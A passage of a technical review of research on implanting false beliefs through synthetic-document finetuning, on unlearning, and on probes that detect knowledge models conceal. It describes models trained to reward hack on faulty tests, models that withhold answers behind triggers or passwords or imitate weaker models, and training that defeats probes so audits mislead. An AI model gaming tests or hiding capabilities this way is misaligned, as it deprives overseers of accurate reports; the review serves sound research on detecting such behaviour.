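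By this measure, the model no longer treated the falsehood as false, yet it abandoned the falsehood in about half of the conversations. The measure also didn't predict which falsehoods the model would abandon, except in the version with reinforcement learning. Apparently, a model can stop marking a claim as false while the prompt supports that claim, even though the old fact remains available. The training also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so part of the change may be a general loss of scepticism towards text in the system prompt.

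### Does the change spread to related beliefs?

If training displaces an old fact, beliefs that depended on it should change too. The study that found side effects of SDF in a 3-billion-parameter model tested this with Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. It implanted three egregious claims: the false baking advice, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the dependence of calculation results on where the calculation is done. For each claim, the study used a difference-of-means probe on a middle layer to estimate the probability that each of 60 statements was true: 20 related statements that should become more likely, 20 negations of related statements, and 20 unrelated controls.

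| Claim | Model | Implanted claim | Related statements | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking advice | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Baking advice | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Location-dependent maths | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
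| Location-dependent maths | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The probe's estimate for the implanted claim rose every time. In the smaller model, the estimates for related statements rose as well, but some of the controls moved too, which makes the spread look less like reasoning. In the larger model, the controls mostly stayed the same, and the estimates for related statements clearly rose only for the claim about mathematics. After training on the baking advice, the probe's estimate for that claim in the larger model was still slightly below one half.

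These readings don't show that the larger model keeps its beliefs in separate compartments. One statement related to the dwarf planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, and a person who learned of the planet might reasonably not change their mind about that. The probe also rated the dwarf planet as probably real before any training, so there was little contrary belief to displace. More importantly, the study probed consequences of the new claims, not the old facts.

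It also reports that statements with estimates near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle, and concludes that confident beliefs aren't protected. This could partly be because the probe separates true from false less sharply after training. In the 8B model, the average gap between its estimates for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false documents. The gap didn't change after training on ordinary dialogues, but it fell to 0.75 after training on mathematical reasoning, so false documents aren't the only cause. However, the unrelated controls showed no tendency for estimates near 0 or 1 to move more, which suggests that the weaker separation isn't the whole explanation.

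Sutradhar and Roger found another kind of spread when they asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original Qwen3 8B gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8% of being real, which rose to 34% after SDF on a single false fact. The models remained about 95% confident that real things were real, so training on one falsehood seems to make a model more willing to accept unfamiliar things as real without weakening its knowledge of familiar ones.

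### From answers to actions

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reported that implanted claims may affect only a narrow range of a model's behaviour. The study used SDF to train models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on directly related questions, but not on loosely related questions or in practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions did affect a later test of gender bias. The two kinds of training differed in subject as well as format, so the comparison can't show that the document format caused the narrower effect. However, *From Style to Facts* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 models generalise facts much better from questions and answers than from articles.

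Slocum and colleagues' models usually applied implanted claims in practical tasks. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), however, in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe models that recalled a claim when asked but ignored it during a task. Differences in how the researchers prepared the training data may explain part of the disagreement. Højmark and Scheurer got better results by leaving out the web pages and the tag that Slocum and colleagues had added. In some experiments, writing documents closer to the task also helped. For a task that involves revising code in one programming language, for example, they suggest documents about European rules for that language, because general remarks about European regulators might not affect the model's work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes the same difficulty and also left out the tag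 and the web pages.

If these changes are enough to make the model act on the claim, it had probably stored the claim all along but failed to retrieve it. So a model that states a falsehood but doesn't act on it may not be falling back on the old fact. Researchers would have to check whether its actions fit the old fact or neither version.

### Which conditions matter most?

The best-supported difference is between training and prompting, because Slocum et al. and Sutradhar and Roger each compared the two methods on the same claims. Both found that trained claims survived challenges better than prompted ones. However, they measured how well the new claim lasted, which is only indirect evidence of what happened to the old fact.

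Prior plausibility is a good predictor of whether training implants a claim, but researchers have mostly studied it by comparing different claims, which also differ in subject and in how much the model has read about them. Plausibility also matters less in some conditions. Negation neglect affected even absurd claims. Prompt-conditioned SDF did badly on claims about events after the model's training data ends, although ordinary SDF implants these easily. Sutradhar and Roger suggest this is because a model with no knowledge of an event attributes the claim to the prompt.

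#### How entrenched the old fact is

A plausible claim can still contradict something the model has read thousands of times. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tests how well SDF overrides such an association, using the case of reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to reward hack in training often start to misbehave in other ways, probably because they already associate reward hacking with bad conduct.

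Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to reward hack on coding problems with faulty tests, it misbehaved more than a model without the documents. Its scores on a combined measure of misalignment ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. For comparison, they also wrote 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which the model didn't already associate with each other. The model trained on these documents became more consequentialist once it learned to reward hack.

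They conclude that SDF forms new associations more easily than it overrides old ones. If so, a model can keep an old association even when its new belief passes the usual conversational tests. But the result comes from one model, the two sets of documents differed in more than the age of the association, and whether reward hacking is acceptable isn't a simple fact like an oven temperature.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, trained Qwen2.5 models on true and false answers to 52 simple questions and found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. Such facts usually have short, familiar answers, which may make the false replacements easier to learn too. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* found that models remember injected facts for tens of thousands of training steps when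 those facts conflict with common knowledge. However, a model may remember a falsehood well without representing it as true.

To test entrenchment directly, researchers could train several models on different amounts of text supporting the same old fact, then implant the same falsehood in each. None of these studies did that, so the effect of entrenchment on individual facts remains a conjecture.

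#### Documents and model size

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, false answers usually appeared after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious claims needed more. Varied documents mainly helped the models apply the claim in new contexts. The share of documents that support the old fact may be as important as the number of documents. When 10% of Churina and colleagues' training examples were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases. With 50% false examples the figure was 27–33%, and with 90% or more it exceeded 55%. The models' preferences tended to stay stable and then switch abruptly, with no noticeable drop in certainty in between.

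Churina and colleagues restored the right answer in up to 57% of cases by copying a hidden state from the original model into the altered one. This doesn't show that the altered model still stored the old fact, because the copied state itself may have contained the answer.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Churina and colleagues saw the highest rate of false answers, about 64%, in their largest model (7B parameters). In the probe study, the 8B model changed more selectively than the 3B one. Sutradhar and Roger's 27B model acted on about 90% of the facts in its prompt, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Larger models may track where a claim came from better, though this comparison also involved a different generation of Qwen. It is unknown whether they are also more likely to keep the old fact, since none of these experiments tested for this across a range of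 sizes.

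## Can probes still find knowledge in the hidden states of unlearned models?

Unlearning doesn't give a model a new answer to represent as true, so researchers who probe an unlearned model look only for the old one. Two studies from September 2026 seem to disagree about whether the model's hidden states still contain it. One used a trained decoder to recover answers from the hidden states. The other found that the hidden states barely distinguished the right answer from the wrong ones. Both studies tested NPO, which makes the forget-set answers less probable, and RMU, which pushes forget-set hidden states towards random targets.

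### Linear probes on unlearned models

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on a model called "Who's Harry Potter". Other researchers had made the model by finetuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot on Harry Potter text in which generic terms replaced the distinctive ones. It scored 77% lower than the original on a measure of how familiar its continuations of Harry Potter passages seemed. Lynch and colleagues trained linear probes to choose between two answers to trivia questions. The probes were as accurate for the unlearned model as for the original on easy questions, and slightly less accurate on hard ones.

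The probes found little knowledge that was missing from the unlearned model's answers, because the model also did nearly as well as the original when asked the trivia questions directly. The finetuning had mostly changed how it continued stories. The easy questions were also a weak test, since a model that had never read the books might be able to rule out some of the wrong answers.

Later studies used WMDP, four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Researchers train a linear classifier to pick the right option on half of the questions and test it on the other half. The original version of the classifier uses the model's middle layers. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) describes one that uses the model's output scores instead. After successful unlearning, the classifier should be right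 25% of the time, the same as guessing.

RMU did well on this test. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test is too easy for an unlearning method to pass. Unlearning can make a model fail every multiple-choice question by disturbing how it ranks the four options, even if its hidden states contain enough information to write out the answer.

### What an output matrix can hide

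Reisizadeh and colleagues begin with a theorem about the last step of the computation, in which the model turns its final hidden state R into a score for every word:

scores = WR + b

W is the output matrix and b is a fixed list of numbers. The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If moving R along some direction v adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities don't change, so they contain no information about where R lies along v.

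The invented two-word model from earlier has such a direction. Its output matrix holds (2, 0) for radium and (0, 2) for krypton, so the hidden state (1, 2) gives them scores of 2 and 4. Moving the hidden state by (1, 1) to (2, 3) raises the scores to 4 and 6, but krypton is still about 7.4 times as probable as radium. An unlearned model could shift its hidden state this way whenever the true answer was radium. The output probabilities would stay the same, but a probe that added the two coordinates would detect the shift.

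Reisizadeh and colleagues call v ε-insensitive if every entry of Wv lies within ε of the same number. Let S be the sensitive fact, C the text so far, Z the next word, and μ the average position along v for each value of S. They derive two bounds on mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

N(μ) measures how widely μ is spread, and τ² is the variance of random noise along v. The first bound is an upper limit on how much the output reveals about S, and it shrinks as the output matrix becomes less sensitive to v. The second is a lower limit on how much information about S the hidden state contains, and it doesn't depend on ε. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about S, however much the hidden state contains.

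The theorem shows that a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the output, but only experiments can show whether any unlearning method produces such a model. A direction in the hidden state that has exactly no effect on the output probabilities is unlikely to arise by accident. The output matrix of LLaMA2-7B turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores, and moving along that direction would have to change every score by the same amount. The theorem also covers only the last hidden state, whereas the experiments mostly probe earlier layers. An answer that is decodable in an earlier layer may disappear because later layers change it, regardless of the output matrix.

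Another problem is that the proof assumes the hidden state contains noise independent of the text. An ordinary language model computes its hidden state exactly from the text, so it can't meet this condition. The two bounds depend on this assumption, although the arithmetic about blind directions doesn't.

### Recovering answers with a generative probe

To look for hidden answers, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix for each layer of an unlearned model. They gave the model a question and the answer so far, took the hidden state from that layer, and trained the matrix to predict the next token of the answer. Each matrix starts as a copy of the model's own output matrix, so before training, this generative probe works just like the logit lens. They trained the probe on 80% of the forget set's questions and used it to generate answers to the other 20%.

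The researchers used three benchmarks. In TOFU, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had to forget 400 questions and answers about 20 invented authors. In MUSE, LLaMA2-7B had to forget BBC news articles. For WMDP, they made the biology questions open-ended, used them to test unlearned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, and had another language model grade the answers.

On TOFU, the probes recovered more from the hidden states than the models revealed in their outputs, for almost every method. NPO and two related methods reduced word-for-word copying of the MUSE articles to almost nothing, but the probes recovered a good deal of the text from several layers. On questions about facts in the articles, probes on the final layers did better than the models' outputs. On WMDP, the outputs of models treated with NPO and two other methods scored close to zero, while the probes recovered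 substantial content. RMU had the lowest accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions, 31% compared with about 42% for NPO and its variant SimNPO, but the generative probe recovered considerably more from the RMU model than from the other two.

One MUSE question was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005 according to the article. After NPO, the model answered "2004", but the probe on layer 28 output "2005". After SimNPO, the model answered "2000", and the probe again output "2005".

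The model seems to hold a fact that it doesn't state, but a model that had never seen the article might also guess 2005. John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, which newspapers around the world reported, and LLaMA2-7B probably learned this in its original training. The researchers could have checked by applying the probe to a retain model, trained without the article, but they report no such comparison.

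Some independent evidence supports the idea that unlearning mainly affects the later part of the computation. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared the hidden states for the same text before and after unlearning. The states pointed in nearly the same direction for the first two thirds of the layers and then diverged sharply. But two hidden states can be very similar overall and still differ in the small part that carries a particular answer, so this doesn't show that the answer survived.

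### Recognising the right option

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, approached the problem through the concealed information test from criminal investigation. An investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and checks whether the suspect reacts more strongly to it. Dingeto's version gives a language model a multiple-choice question and takes the hidden state x at the last token of each option, at one chosen layer. The probe's direction w comes from questions that the model can answer:

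w = average over known questions of (x for the right option − average x for the wrong options)

For a new question, each option j gets the score

rⱼ = xⱼ · w

and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises. This is the difference-of-means method applied within each question, which removes most of what the options have in common, such as the topic.

The method needs very little data. Using only ten questions whose answers the model knew, it picked out the right answer 82% of the time when the model was instructed to answer wrongly. Dingeto says it needs no labelled set of true statements, but researchers still need an answer key to establish which questions the model knows.

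Dingeto first told eight models to give wrong answers. The probe found the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions that the models didn't know. Chance was 0.25. Further tests used models that someone had trained to withhold answers, some of which give the right answer only when the prompt contains a trigger or password. Dingeto also tested models after unlearning:

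| Model | Treatment | Recognition before unlearning | Recognition after treatment | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | – | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained to imitate a weaker model | – | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Locked with a password | – | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Circuit-breaking | – | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
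| Qwen2.5 7B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 | – |
| Zephyr 7B | NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 | – |

Recognition stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 in three of the four models trained to withhold answers, all except the one that imitated a weaker model. Unlearning reduced recognition in Gemma and Qwen to about the level for questions whose answers the model had never known, but reduced it less in Zephyr. Circuit-breaking, like RMU, trains the model to alter its hidden states, yet the right answer remained easy to read after circuit-breaking.

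#### Is the probe only reading the output?

If there are only two options and the model always picks the wrong one, a probe can find the right answer by detecting the model's choice and reversing it. A probe that Dingeto trained in this setting scored 0.985. To remove the shortcut, Dingeto used questions with more than two options, fitted the probe while the model answered honestly, and tested it while the model concealed its answers. The two-option probe fell to chance, but the recognition probe still worked.

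Dingeto also tested whether the model uses the recognition direction w. Adding w to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that directly promotes the option's letter in the output had no effect. So the recognition direction influences answers, though in most cases adding it didn't change them.

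#### Detecting a withheld answer

Someone checking a released model may not know the right answer. For that case, Dingeto fits the direction on an earlier version of the same model, then subtracts the chosen option's score from the highest score of any option. A large difference suggests that the model represents one answer as correct but gives another. On the model trained to need a trigger, this method separated withheld answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the model's behaviour. The two AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.85 for the password-locked model, and 0.85 and 0.86 for the circuit-broken one.

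These differences are modest partly because the last two models conceal their knowledge by giving wrong answers with low confidence, which an observer can detect from the output probabilities. Dingeto found that as Gemma's confidence in its wrong answers increased, the behavioural detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the internal detector's stayed near 0.95.

The method also works to some extent without a list of options. Dingeto sampled several answers from an honest model and used the probe to choose among them. The probe's choice was right 71% of the time, compared with 56% for choosing the most consistent answer.

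#### What a failure to recognise means

Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back while the weights stay fixed. This is a weaker standard than erasure from the weights, since further training can often restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. The low recognition scores show that this probe can no longer decode the right answer when the model reads the question, but the weights may still store it.

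The loss seems to depend on the subject. When Dingeto applied RMU only to cybersecurity, recognition on cybersecurity questions fell to 0.34, below the 0.42 for unknown questions. Recognition also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry, so the unlearning affected related subjects but didn't break the probe everywhere. But this evidence comes from a single training run, and the Qwen and Zephyr models, which other researchers had unlearned, had lost knowledge well beyond the intended subject.

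### Why the two studies differ

RMU's training objective helps explain how both results could be right. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split it into two parts. For m forget-set hidden states z with d coordinates each, an average z̄ and a fixed random target t, it is

|z̄ − t|²/d + Σ|z − z̄|²/(md)

Lowering the first term moves the average towards the target, and lowering the second pulls all the hidden states together. In one TOFU answer that the model should forget, an author's father is a florist and the mother is a game developer. If RMU moved the hidden states for both parents all the way to the target, later layers could not distinguish them, and no probe on those layers could recover either occupation.

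Actual training stops short of this, and small differences between the hidden states remain. Dingeto's probe applies one direction to every question, so it can detect a difference between right and wrong options only if many questions share it. A generative probe is far more flexible. Its matrix has about 131 million adjustable weights for a 7-billion-parameter model like LLaMA2 or Zephyr, so it might pick up irregular differences that a single direction misses.

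This flexibility also makes the generative probe's successes harder to interpret, because the probe can learn facts from its own training questions. TOFU has 20 questions about each of the 20 authors to be forgotten. If the researchers divided the questions at random, about 16 on each author went into training and four into testing. A probe that learns an author's genre and home country in training can use them in its answers to the test questions, even if unlearning had removed everything except the ability to tell authors apart. On WMDP, a probe could learn the typical vocabulary of the answers and earn partial credit from the grader. Dingeto's direction has only one number per coordinate, so it can't store facts about individual questions in this way.

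There is another reason to suspect that some of the recovered knowledge came from the probe's training. Recognising an answer is usually easier than producing it, so if an RMU model's hidden states contained enough information to write out the answer, we would expect at least some trace of it when the model reads that answer among four options. Alternatively, RMU may remove the signal for correctness but leave associations from which a decoder can assemble an answer. The old fact would then be decodable, but the model would no longer represent it as true. Neither study tested this possibility.

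#### The missing retain model

A probe result on an unlearned model means little unless we know what the same probe would find in a model that never had the knowledge. The probe might do better than chance even there, because related material can teach a model features that help the probe. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used this kind of baseline for image classifiers, comparing unlearned networks with ten networks retrained from scratch without one class of images. On a measure of hidden-state similarity with a maximum of 1, the retrained networks averaged 0.80 with each other for images of the missing class, which shows how much networks differ through ordinary variation between training runs. Five unlearned networks that never identified the class correctly scored between 0.02 and 0.63 against the retrained ones.

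Reisizadeh and colleagues compared their probes with the unlearned model's outputs and with the original model, but not with a retain model. Dingeto used questions that the model had never been able to answer. That is a better check on the probe, but these questions may be harder or more obscure than those the model once knew, so they don't fully replace a retain model. For knowledge from a model's original training, as with WMDP, creating a retain model would require retraining the whole model without the relevant texts. This is much easier for TOFU, because the model learns about the invented authors in a short round of finetuning.

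#### Different facts and models

How a model learned a fact may affect what a probe finds. TOFU and MUSE test material the model was recently finetuned on, while WMDP mostly tests knowledge from original training. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested a probe trained on texts that a small model had memorised in its original training. The probe did no better than chance at detecting a text they had added by finetuning. Results from one kind of material may therefore not hold for the other.

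This can't explain the whole disagreement, because both studies applied RMU and NPO to Zephyr and tested its knowledge of biology. On Zephyr, the only model they share, their results are closer than the headline figures suggest, and both found some sign of the old answers. Recognition remained at 0.46 after RMU and 0.51 after NPO, well above the chance level of 0.25, and Dingeto calls the NPO result a partial drop.

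Researchers could settle this by applying both probes to the same TOFU models, including one trained without the forget set (the retain model), with no author appearing in both the probe's training and test questions. If the generative probe still did better on an unlearned model than on the retain model, the extra knowledge would have to come from the unlearned model.

### Traces of the forget set

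Other studies look for signs that a model has seen certain data instead of trying to recover answers. In Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Y is a label for whether a text belongs to the forget set, B is its hidden state in the model before unlearning, and U is its hidden state afterwards. The audit splits the information about Y into a part unique to each model and a part they share:

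I(Y; B) = unique to B + shared

I(Y; U) = unique to U + shared

Goel and colleagues call the part unique to B "unlearned knowledge" and the shared part "residual knowledge". To estimate the shared part, they train a logistic regression probe on the last hidden states of each model and penalise the two probes for disagreeing. On TOFU, they got these results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in bits:

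| Method | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the forget set | – | 0.002 |

RMU left the least information, as Dingeto's results would suggest, but still far more than retraining did. The comparison with a retrained model strengthens the evidence because it shows that the measure can come close to zero when a model was never trained on the data. Results for Gemma and Qwen models were similar.

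The exact values are probably less reliable than the ranking, which is the same in all three model families. By the first equation, the two columns should add up to the same total for every method, since the model before unlearning is always the same, but the totals range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU.

More importantly, a model could recognise that a question belongs to the forget set without retaining the answer, just as a person can remember having read a novel but not how it ended. The audit is relevant to someone who wants all traces of their data removed, but it is weak evidence about whether an unlearned model still represents a particular fact. Its results don't contradict those of the generative probes, which tested for the content of answers on the same benchmark.

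#### A general sign of memorisation

Rupa and Andy looked for a sign of memorisation shared by different texts. One of their models, Pythia-70M, can recite the opening of a standard software licence. They paired this and other memorised texts with paraphrases that the model couldn't recite. They then trained a linear probe to tell the two apart on all but one of the pairs and tested it on the remaining one, so it couldn't succeed just by learning the words of the test text. To allow for ordinary differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe for telling two unmemorised paraphrases apart. The average difference was between 19 and 35 percentage points in three models, the largest of which was Mistral 7B.

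They then applied unlearning methods to much smaller models. In a toy model with about 800,000 parameters, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and "I don't know" training all stopped the recitation, and so did MEMIT, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 100%. They also trained the toy model to imitate another that had never memorised the texts. The toy model stopped reciting them, but the probe still reached 92% accuracy on it, compared with at most 66% on the model it imitated. This shows that two models can behave alike while their hidden states differ.

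In Pythia-70M, the probe scored 93% before unlearning, 93% after gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training, and 86% after RMU. If the test consisted of seven memorised texts and seven paraphrases, as these percentages suggest, the probe got only one more text wrong after RMU.

The probe may also detect something other than memorisation. In a version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, the average difference was still 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained model. The random model's signal was strongest in the first layer and vanished by the last, while the trained model's peaked in the fourth of six layers, so results from deeper layers are better evidence of memorisation.

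Even there, the model doesn't seem to rely much on the sign of memorisation that the probe detects. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the hidden states at the fourth layer, the signal in that layer fell sharply, but the model went on reciting the texts almost as before. So detecting this signal after unlearning doesn't show that the model still stores the text itself.

### Training a model against a probe

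If a probe can recover unlearned knowledge, an obvious remedy is to train the model until the probe fails. Reisizadeh and colleagues call their version PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression). It adds a term to the usual unlearning objective:

minimise: forget loss + α · retain loss − β · average probe loss

The probe loss measures how badly generative probes on several layers predict the forget set. The probes learn to recover the text while the model learns to make them fail, and α and β set the balance. After PARS, the probe output "2 Silicon Valley techies" for the question about Elton John's party, and the model answered 2012.

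The overall improvement was smaller than this example suggests. On TOFU, the share of the model's answers that contained the forgotten fact fell from 26.7% to 13.0%, compared with 15.6% for the best other method. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per question, their leakage score fell from 84.3 before unlearning to 73.7, compared with 75.9 after NPO. The study's introduction calls the forgetting on TOFU perfect, but these figures don't support that. PARS added about two hours of training on each benchmark and needed an estimated 15% to 50% more memory.

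Shkabrii and colleagues propose a different method, PINT, which trains the last hidden state to be statistically independent of the next token on forget-set text. If it succeeds completely, the model can predict the forgotten text no better than by guessing. Unlike RMU, PINT doesn't require the hidden states to collapse to one point, so the model can still give varied wrong answers, such as "actor" and "literature professor" for the parents' occupations. PINT addresses the gap in Reisizadeh and colleagues' theorem because it acts on the hidden state to which the output matrix is applied. But it doesn't directly constrain earlier layers, where a generative probe might still find the answer.

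Training against a probe makes that probe a poor test of the result. Rupa and Andy's method reduces the difference between memorised and unmemorised texts along the direction their probe reads. Afterwards, a newly trained probe got every test text in Pythia-70M wrong. That probe is as informative as one that is always right, because anyone can reverse its labels, but an auditor might take its 0% accuracy to mean that the memorised texts had left no trace. Erasure should bring a two-way probe's accuracy close to 50%, and Rupa and Andy recommend reporting either the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher.

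A model may still have the knowledge even when a probe's accuracy is at chance. Dingeto trained a model to answer correctly when the prompt contained a trigger and wrongly otherwise, while also removing the difference between right and wrong options that the recognition probe relies on. Without the trigger, recognition fell to 0.34, compared with 0.31 for unknown questions. Other linear probes and a nonlinear one also failed. Yet the model still got 71% of the questions right with the trigger. Without it, the model got only 11% right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must still have been working out the right answer to avoid it.

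## What does activation patching show about how deep unlearning goes?

A probe that recovers an answer from an unlearned model may have learned part of that answer during its own training. Activation patching needs no trained decoder, because a language model's later layers do the decoding. Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn what Marie Curie discovered. Researchers run the unlearned model on "Marie Curie discovered" and copy its hidden state at the last word after, say, layer 10. They then run the original model on the same words, replacing its hidden state at that word and layer with the copy. If the original model still continues with "radium", the copied state apparently contains enough information for the remaining layers to produce the answer.

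Patching tests whether the original model's layers that normally turn hidden states into answers can use the information in the unlearned model's hidden state. This is a stricter test than probing, which tests only whether the information can be read and may pick up a pattern that has no effect on the output. But a successful patch doesn't show that the unlearned model itself uses the information, or that either model represents the fact as true.

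Patching usually involves one model and two prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) extended it to two models and one prompt. They gave models sentences such as "The apple is in Box F" and asked what a particular box contained. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and a version finetuned on arithmetic was right 82%. When they copied the outputs of certain attention heads from the finetuned model into the original, the original did as well as the finetuned one. So two models with a common origin can be similar enough that one can use the other's internal vectors. This may not hold if an unlearning method has deliberately scrambled the hidden states.

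*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying also matters. Copying from a run that has the answer into one that lacks it tests whether the copied state is sufficient to produce the answer. Copying the other way tests whether the overwritten state was necessary. If a model has two routes to "radium" and either is enough, blocking one changes nothing, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the blocked route plays no part. Some models also have backup components that become active when others fail, and these can compensate for much of the loss.

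### Restoring an unlearned model piece by piece

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used patching to find out which parts of a model unlearning changes. They studied knowledge that two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, had learned in their original training. For each model they chose ten familiar concepts, such as Harry Potter or the Olympic Games, and trained the model to unlearn them using about 6,000 passages per concept. They used two unlearning methods. One was gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on other text, and the other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply to another.

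In ROME's formulas, an MLP block multiplies a key by a matrix. Hong and colleagues call the numbers in the key coefficients (m) and the parts of the matrix value vectors (v):

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each value vector makes certain words more likely, and its coefficient sets how strongly it contributes on a given prompt. ROME changes the value vectors and leaves the coefficients at "Curie" unchanged. Unlearning could instead change only the coefficients, so that a value vector that promotes "Hogwarts" stays in the weights but contributes little when someone asks about Harry Potter.

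To test this, Hong and colleagues restored one kind of component at a time to its original state, in five neighbouring layers at once. They measured how far the model's output scores returned to those of the original model, over the next 30 tokens after each of ten questions per concept:

recovery = 1 − (squared difference after restoring / squared difference before restoring)

| Component restored | Recovery |
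|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | above 0.3–0.4 |
| Coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at best |

Restoring the attention outputs also changes the coefficients in later layers. When the researchers held everything else fixed, restoring attention produced a recovery of only about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the late coefficients still produced 0.8. They conclude that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge intact and changes how the model retrieves it. The models use these late layers for every topic, which may explain why their answers to unrelated questions changed too.

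The value-vector result is strong evidence that changes to those vectors don't explain the missing answers. The recovery from the coefficients is weaker evidence about what the model still stores, because the restored coefficients come from the original model and may simply bring its answer back, as in Churina and colleagues' patching experiment. A value vector that promotes "Hogwarts" also isn't enough to store the fact that Harry Potter went to school there. That fact depends on what activates the vector, and unlearning might have destroyed that connection.

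Other work also points to suppression. Xie and colleagues, who mainly studied weight-edited models, found attention heads that stayed active for supposedly unlearned facts. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) restores features found with sparse autoencoders and reports that most approximate unlearning methods leave recoverable information in intermediate layers. But a direct test of the connection would need hidden states from the unlearned model itself.

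### The Unlearning Depth Score

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues turned such a test into the Unlearning Depth Score. It requires three models: the full model (trained on all the data), the retain model and the unlearned model. They used facts about TOFU's invented authors and split each answer into a beginning, such as "predominantly writes in the genre of", and the words that carry the fact, such as "historical fiction". The models receive the question and the true answer as text, and the score depends only on the probabilities they assign to the tokens of the fact.

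The first stage copies the retain model's hidden states into the full model, one layer at a time, at the positions where the full model predicts those tokens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how much this lowers the log-probability of the fact, averaged over its tokens:

Δ₁(ℓ) = log P(fact), full model − log P(fact), full model with the retain model's state

A large drop means the full model's hidden state at that layer contains information about the author that the retain model's hidden state lacks. Layers where the drop is 0.05 or less don't count.

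The second stage repeats the procedure with hidden states from the unlearned model, which gives Δ₂(ℓ). If unlearning has erased the fact, the unlearned model's states should do as much damage as the retain model's, so Δ₂ should be close to Δ₁. If the fact is intact, Δ₂ should be close to zero. The score for one fact is a weighted average over the layers that count:

r(ℓ) = Δ₂(ℓ) / Δ₁(ℓ), limited to between 0 and 1

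score = Σ Δ₁(ℓ) r(ℓ) / Σ Δ₁(ℓ)

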